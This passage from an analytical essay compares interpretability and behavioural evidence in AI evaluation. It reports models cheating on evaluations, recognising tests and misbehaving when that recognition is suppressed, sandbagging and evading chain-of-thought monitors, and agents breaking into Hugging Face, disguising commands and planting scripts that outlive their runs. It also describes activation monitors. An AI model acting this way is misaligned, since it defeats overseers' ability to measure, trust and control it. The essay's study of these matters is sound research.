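Wang and colleagues argue that training moves the model towards a darker character that it could already play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper reports that a model trained on insecure code used fewer effective directions in its activations than the original model or one trained on secure code. Both changes could happen together, and successful steering with a persona feature doesn't rule out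 the damage.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders did well in the persona study because they suggested an explanation nobody had to think of in advance. They have done much worse at detecting something researchers have already specified. For that task, the strongest baseline is usually a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations.

After a comparison of this kind, Google DeepMind decided in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on activations from one of Google's Gemma 2 models to recognise harmful requests. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests and making others innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the detectors on other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent framings that had not appeared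 in training.

They measured success by the chance that a detector gives a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even under the new conditions. A detector based on one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones.

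Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced the drop on new requests to 0.039. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly for new requests.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison using 113 datasets, on subjects ranging from grammar to whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected features to help most when good training data was scarce, so they tested very few examples, very unequal classes, false labels, and test inputs that differed from the training inputs. The features did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. With plenty of balanced data, detectors based on features beat the other methods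 on 2.2% of datasets.

The detectors' win rate depended heavily on the probes they were compared with. The detectors won 19.6% of the time when they could use features from every token of a text instead of only the last, while the competing probes still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probes a comparable way to use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. Most of the advantage in the first comparison was therefore due to a weak competitor.

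They also found a clear example of an account of a component that failed on new inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" was too broad, even though it fitted every example it was based on. Some features do work across several languages, including ones that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

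These results show that breaking activations down into named parts doesn't necessarily improve prediction. They don't favour behavioural evidence over internal evidence, because both kinds of detector read the model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of a model's true features might give only a small advantage in such tasks. Nobody has such a list, which is why *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is difficult to tell whether the features these autoencoders find are meaningful.

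These results fit what Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In his team's experience, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses about behaviour that researchers don't understand, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Smith and colleagues give an example of the first use. Through a feature for question marks, they noticed that only the harmless requests in an early version of their data were phrased as questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Fixing this also helped the linear probe.

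Orgad and colleagues want to judge research on internals by its usefulness. By their standard, a method should do better than ordinary prompting or fine-tuning, work in different settings, and change the intended behaviour without damaging other abilities. The toxic persona feature would have trouble meeting this standard as a remedy for misalignment, because fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of correct code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The feature seems more useful as a warning. The linear probe for harmful requests does well by the same standard, although it does not explain how the model recognises them.

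### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without having learned what people would assume it had. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where a planet would go next, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravity, which determines the orbits.

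Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the model had learned this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to calculate forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, but it predicted the forces on planets poorly. When they searched for a formula that fit its predictions, they got a law that made no physical sense, and the law differed between samples of solar systems. They concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb that worked for predicting orbits but didn't carry over to related tasks.

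They reached this conclusion from the model's outputs, without identifying any of its components. They needed access to the model's weights to retrain it, but didn't have to interpret them. The test can't rule out that some part of the network represented gravity in a form that the brief training failed to use. But a developer who wanted to adapt the model to calculate forces would have learned from the test that a near-perfect record on orbits was no reason to expect success.

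## How well test scores predict without any account of components

Vafa and colleagues' transformer reliably predicted where a planet would go next, although it never learned the law of gravity. Evaluators, too, may often need only reliable predictions. If test scores predict how a model will do on new tasks, and do so across models with very different internals, evaluators can justify such predictions without examining any network.

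### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, is usually informative for only a few years, because weak models all score close to zero and later models all score close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks in its Capabilities Index.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

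1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and one unit below, 12%. Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but a model with scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one helps to show how far apart their difficulties are.

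Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It finds that the best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
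| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

A single number summarises a model's performance fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. But a single number leaves out some specialisation. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

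A good fit to past scores is weak evidence of predictive power, because the formula has adjustable values for every model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues also tested whether capability predicts a different measure, the length of the software tasks a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and used it to predict the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Part of this success may be due to both measures rising over time.

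Their forecast of future growth is a harder test because they made it before the result was known. In autumn 2025 they extrapolated an increase of 0.55 units a year on their own scale, or about 13 points a year on the index. GPT-5 scored 150, so the forecast implies a score of about 161 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an uncertainty interval that includes 161. The conversion between scales is rough because the set of benchmarks has changed, and ten months is a short time.

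Ho and colleagues calculate that an earlier forecast, based on a line drawn through the data in September 2024, would have done less well, slightly underestimating the following year's results, probably because of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend by fitting each to early data and scoring its predictions of later data. On three of four measures, including the index, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest, but nobody could have fitted the line for reasoning models before they existed. As Lucas might have expected, the old trend stopped being a good guide when developers changed how they trained their models.

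### Measuring ability in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at the non-profit METR, 2025) expresses a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time the model takes doesn't affect the horizon.

The current version uses 228 software tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR has software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it relies on an expert's value instead. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve of the form

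log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time in minutes).

Suppose a is 3 and b is 0.5 for some model. The log-odds are zero at 64 minutes, so the model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, which is its horizon. It should complete 73% of tasks that take people 16 minutes and 27% of tasks that take them 256 minutes. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the growth of horizons over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

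Nguyen and Fithian tested such curves on METR's tasks, which METR had grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. They held back a fifth of the families at a time and predicted success on those from the rest. The time a task takes people predicted AI success well overall, but tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. An increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Allowing the curve to flatten in that range, a statistical change that used no information about the networks, improved its predictions on all 12 of their measures.

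The time a task takes people still leaves out something important about it. If that time were all that mattered, a model's repeated attempts at a task should all have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Some tasks suit a particular model better than others that take people equally long. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of paid work.

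Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and said this was on trend. But the interval around that estimate ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so it was also consistent with noticeably slower or faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, in which case seven months would be too long a doubling time for recent models. Kwa and colleagues' boldest extrapolation was that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, and that deadline has not yet passed.

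### Matching demands with abilities

A single overall score can't explain why a model fails one question and passes another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to explain this by rating what each question demands. They used 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written rules, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on.

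A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no more on any other scale. One version of Meta's Llama, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should barely change its ability. This method implements Burden's proposal to measure capabilities instead of raw scores.

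Zhou and colleagues give a small example with four abilities. The names of the scales here are only for illustration.

| | Spatial reasoning | Natural science | Verbal comprehension | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 in natural science and the model has only level 2. Improving its verbal comprehension wouldn't help, since that is already more than enough. If someone rewrote the question to supply the missing facts and the natural science demand fell to level 1, the model would probably succeed.

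To predict more precisely, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using the ratings and a measure of how easy each question is to guess. The chance that a predictor ranked a question its model got right above one it got wrong was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well on new questions from familiar tasks but reached only 0.69 on new benchmarks. The probabilities predicted from the ratings differed from the observed success rates by only about 1 to 4 percentage points on average.

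Predictions deteriorated more for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, which had the highest overall score, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection contained too few very hard questions. The drop is a serious limitation because evaluators most need predictions for the strongest models.

"The model failed because the question required more scientific knowledge than the model has" explains the failure at a level above components. The explanation isn't circular, because the model's ability is estimated from its answers to other questions. It also suggests what would have changed the result, which Jackson and Pettit wanted from large-scale explanations. It would apply to a different network with the same abilities, so the cause it cites resembles those List and Spiekermann had in mind, whose effects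 don't depend on lower-level details.

There is good but incomplete evidence that these regularities don't depend on a model's internals. The models Zhou and colleagues studied ranged from about one billion parameters to at least 405 billion, and the same scales were useful for all of them. But each model had its own predictor, so this doesn't show that one rule fits every model. The Capabilities Index is better evidence of that, because it gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope, which apply to every model tested on it. Even so, most of these models are transformers trained on similar text, so the regularities may not hold for a very different design.

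The explanation also doesn't cover why a model lacks an ability. Comparing models gives a partial answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics. A developer could use this to decide what to change, but only a controlled experiment would show that the change caused any improvement.

### Cheating on the test

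In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests were checking. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

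| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures may understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence on long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

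METR instead looked at OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is consistent with the index, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below Claude Fable 5. Although one aggregate measure had failed, others were enough to bound the error.

METR lists access to the model's answers and written reasoning, but not to its weights or activations. With this access it found many cases of cheating, and internal evidence might reveal others that it missed. But that evidence wouldn't settle how to score an attempt that everyone agrees was cheating. For that, evaluators need tasks on which the model can't cheat, or a clearer decision about what the score should measure.

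### Broken tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Experienced engineers vetted every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

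OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. If a model could not legitimately pass any of these 82 problems, its score on the full benchmark could not exceed about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that limit.

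There was also an error in the other direction, because some of the problems and solutions were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included when an option that the tests required was added to the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the problems. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for certain tasks.

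OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass, but the score alone doesn't show how many passes were undeserved.

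Reviewing tasks and reading what models wrote was enough to find the broken tests in both audits. An account of a network's components could not have revealed them, because the fault lay in the tests. Memorisation is a fact about the model, but prompting was enough to show that it had occurred. Internal evidence could help to rule memorisation out, which prompting does less well because a model may have learned from a solution that it can't recite.

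These repairs came after OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months, including to track capabilities under its own safety framework. Comparing benchmarks might have raised suspicions sooner. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis, scores on SWE-bench Verified predicted models' time horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

### Average ability and rare harmful acts

These methods work by pooling many ordinary results, so that the peculiarities of single tasks largely cancel out. But a claim that a model will almost never do something harmful depends on the cases that an average hides. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks a model completes 80% of the time. In the earlier example, the horizon falls from 64 minutes at 50% to about 9 minutes at 80%.

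Extending the same curve to 99.9% success gives a quarter of a second. This figure isn't credible, because the curve's shape comes from tasks that models fail fairly often. The curve provides almost no evidence about failures that occur once in a thousand attempts. For those, evaluators need the thousands of clean tests that the sampling bound requires.

A harmful act also depends on a model's tendencies, not only its abilities. Zhou and colleagues' scales measure whether a model could answer a dangerous question, but not whether it would, and the researchers suggest that others add scales for such tendencies. The general trend was a reasonable guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but did not indicate that it would cheat so often. METR learned this by watching the model work, which was possible because the cheating was common and fairly open.

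METR found some reassurance in that openness, since developers who catch obvious misbehaviour would probably also catch something worse. But it added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because the drop could mean either that they had become more trustworthy or that they had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't distinguish these explanations. It says telling them apart would take deep access to internal systems, by which it seems to mean the developer's own training and monitoring, not the network's activations.

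## Evidence from released models and their safety assessments

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic investigated how much the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them as tests. The model had a perfect record on one set of tests, but it usually wrote that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes how researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition and then measured the model's behaviour again.

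### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The tests were 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically in its own interest. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct, but that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window when nobody logs deletions. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100 scenarios and mentioned being tested in more than 80. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%.

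The researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent a test or help the model recognise one. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on such tests during training. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions at every token and ran the scenarios again.

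Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. The model normally refused to delete the files in the compliance scan scenario, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction that represents being tested.

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered along ten random features with the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misbehaviour. It is a good control for the ten chosen features, but a weaker one for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the strengths of those directions varied.

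| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved under suppression | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways, since it still did better than Sonnet 4 under suppression. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

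The 8 to 9% figure is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. It comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and the researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without garbling the answers. Most of the other directions gave between 0 and 5%, and one or two bad actions in 100 are hard to distinguish from chance.

This experiment tests whether an overall score of 0 in 100 depends on the model recognising tests, without explaining how that recognition leads to a refusal. Researchers don't need that explanation to run the experiment, but they do need a way to weaken the recognition. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism. It points out that the model need not be deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

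Without knowing the mechanism, though, it is hard to say what the result implies for real use. A direction might combine test recognition with a tendency to behave well, although nothing in the prompt pairs refers to good or bad conduct. Or suppression might have impaired the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the files, it didn't discuss whether it should, which is unusual for this model even when it misbehaves. If impaired reasoning was the cause, the experiment reveals little about how the model behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

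The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They took ten replies to each of the 100 scenarios from the earlier snapshot and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The features' activity predicted which of these replies would be bad only slightly better than chance. So the features seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation.

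Another method used only the scores that two models give to each possible next token. The researchers calculated

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score),

and let the model write with the amplified scores. If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 2, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 3, which exaggerates whatever changed between the two models. The amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier, including in a case where Sonnet 4.5 itself hadn't mentioned it. This suggests that the ordinary model sometimes had information about being tested that didn't appear in its text.

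### Later Claude models

Claude Haiku 4.5 came out soon afterwards, and Anthropic decided not to report its full results on three extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often said it was being tested, so the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations. The model's outputs were enough to discredit the test, but not to establish what the model would have done if it had believed the scenarios were real.

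Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Suppression made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic also assessed Opus 4.6 with activation oracles and with attribution graphs like those Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives two readings of this result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its test scores suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would also consider this with real users, and suppression would remove a safeguard that normally works. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which reading is right. One way would be to record activations during real attempts at misuse.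 If the same directions are active there, and suppressing them makes the model more compliant, the second reading becomes more likely.

He also reports that steering made Opus 4.6 write less about being tested but had much less effect on recognition that it didn't put into words. Tests in which such steering doesn't change the model's behaviour are therefore less reassuring, because the model may still have recognised the test.

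In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to measure directly whether a model recognised a test without saying so. It used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the same model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, the activations indicated that the model represented the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic also found occasional cases in training where the activations seemed to contain reasoning about how a grader would score the work, including attempts to hide something from the grader. Bowne-Anderson's account of the alignment tests notes that none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

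An evaluator who had only the text would have missed these cases. But the tool's descriptions can include fabricated details, and they don't show how the network uses the information. Bowne-Anderson's *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic treated a concept as well supported when the tool mentioned it consistently at many points in a text. This consistency is useful, but the tool could repeat the same error throughout. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, tools of this kind didn't improve predictions about ordinary models.

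The same summary reports that, surprisingly, steering with directions for positive emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, while steering with directions for negative emotions made it less likely. This causal finding could help a developer decide what to monitor, but it leaves open how the directions have this effect.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on new models as they came out. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression raised deception and the omission of important information slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the effect modest. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely differ between tests and real use. This measurement matters more, because a model that is as likely to suspect a test during real use as during an actual test causes evaluators much less trouble. However,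 Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour, and a model can distinguish tests from real use while still behaving much the same in both.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5's activations to interpret misbehaviour that its outputs had already revealed. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while it took them. Teaching the model the rule it was breaking might have been enough to fix this if it hadn't recognised the transgression, but if it had, the developer has to change what the model does with that information.

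### Written reasoning as evidence

Researchers call a reasoning model's written reasoning its *chain of thought*. This text is an output that anyone with access can read, but it is also part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier steps to work out the next one. On a long problem, the text serves as working memory. If the model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, someone who reads that reasoning can see part of how the model does the task.

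A model's written reasoning may still be incomplete or misleading. Much of the network's computation for each token never appears in the text, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has described a method of addition it didn't use. Written reasoning therefore provides more information than a final answer alone, but it doesn't fully explain how the model's components produce that answer.

Behavioural evidence can be enough to show that a test score is suspect. Apollo Research, which tested Sonnet 4.5 externally, couldn't rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it recognised tests, Fortune (2025) reported. Apollo had met the same problem that month in a study with OpenAI, which tested whether a training method could reduce scheming. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding the true objectives. The training greatly reduced covert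 actions such as secretly breaking rules. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and Apollo and OpenAI found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

Such studies depend on models writing down what matters, and this has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's *monitorability* has fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines this as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it with and without pushing the model to evade its monitors. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"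 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting lower monitorability across most lengths of output. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. According to Forkast, it scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor catches it. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and a monitor that reads a model's actions can catch many violations whatever the reasoning contains.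 Still, a fall in flags is less reassuring when the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This makes sense if models must write out their reasoning to solve hard tasks, but design changes could make that less necessary. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning steps. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring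 valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

### Explaining the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents did it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

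METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Each task asked an agent to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve this way, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without hacking the program. Many of them therefore didn't need to steal the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in any other way than the one the task specified. This belief was false, since OpenAI hadn't included that check.

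METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, based on the attackers' reasoning. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An attacker could have several motives, but information about the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60 of them. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, but the attackers' actions broadly support them. Some planted scripts that would send information about the scorer to the message board after their own run had ended, when only other agents could benefit from it.

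The reasoning also helps rule out the possibility that the agents misunderstood their instructions. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

METR didn't need activations to work out this explanation. It refers to impossible tasks, a false belief about scoring, and a message board through which agents recruited one another, but not to any component of a network. It is therefore close to the kind of account that Pierucci and colleagues recommend for groups of agents, and it suggests practical changes, such as removing impossible tasks and preventing agents from communicating.

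Activations might have helped investigators check whether the agents' stated motives were the real ones. A behavioural experiment might also have helped, in which investigators told the agents that any correct flag would pass and watched whether they still attacked. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The evidence for the motives therefore comes from what the agents wrote and did at the time.

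Part of that record was false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had disguised the commands they ran, although METR found only small trials of the technique. The agents showed little inclination to falsify their reasoning, which makes that reasoning more credible. It would be less convincing from a model as skilled as Astra at controlling what it writes. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

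METR's inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how to prevent it from happening again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents had followed requests on the message board because earlier training had taught them to collaborate. OpenAI could test this without identifying the components involved, by training a model without that earlier training and putting it in the same situation. Understanding the components might be more useful for predicting whether the tendency would return after later training.

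### What developers now require

After the attack, OpenAI began requiring evidence from inside its models for some of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it writes. When they detect a possible problem, they pass the case to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

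Such a classifier can work even when the chain of thought contains nothing suspicious. Like any probe, it detects behaviour without explaining it. Its value depends on how much misbehaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms, and OpenAI didn't publish those rates with the announcement.

OpenAI has also responded to failures with better behavioural evidence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and that it saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

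Anthropic recommended in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. Its risk reports consider how a model might cause harm and what would prevent it. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview goes through specific pathways to harm. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. Showing that one component withstands an attack doesn't establish that the complete system would.

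Some researchers want developers to present such evidence as a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument, of a kind long used in safety-critical industries, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whether a developer needs evidence from inside the model depends on what the developer argues. A developer who argues that a model will behave as well in use as it did in tests has to show that the good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests, and a suppression experiment could help. If the developer argues instead that monitors will stop a misbehaving model in time, the main evidence needed is how often the monitors succeed.

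Legal obligations also depend on whether a model is released or used internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its approach to models covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It applies to OpenAI's released models, but to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so assessments made only before release would not have covered it.

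### Evidence that outsiders can't repeat

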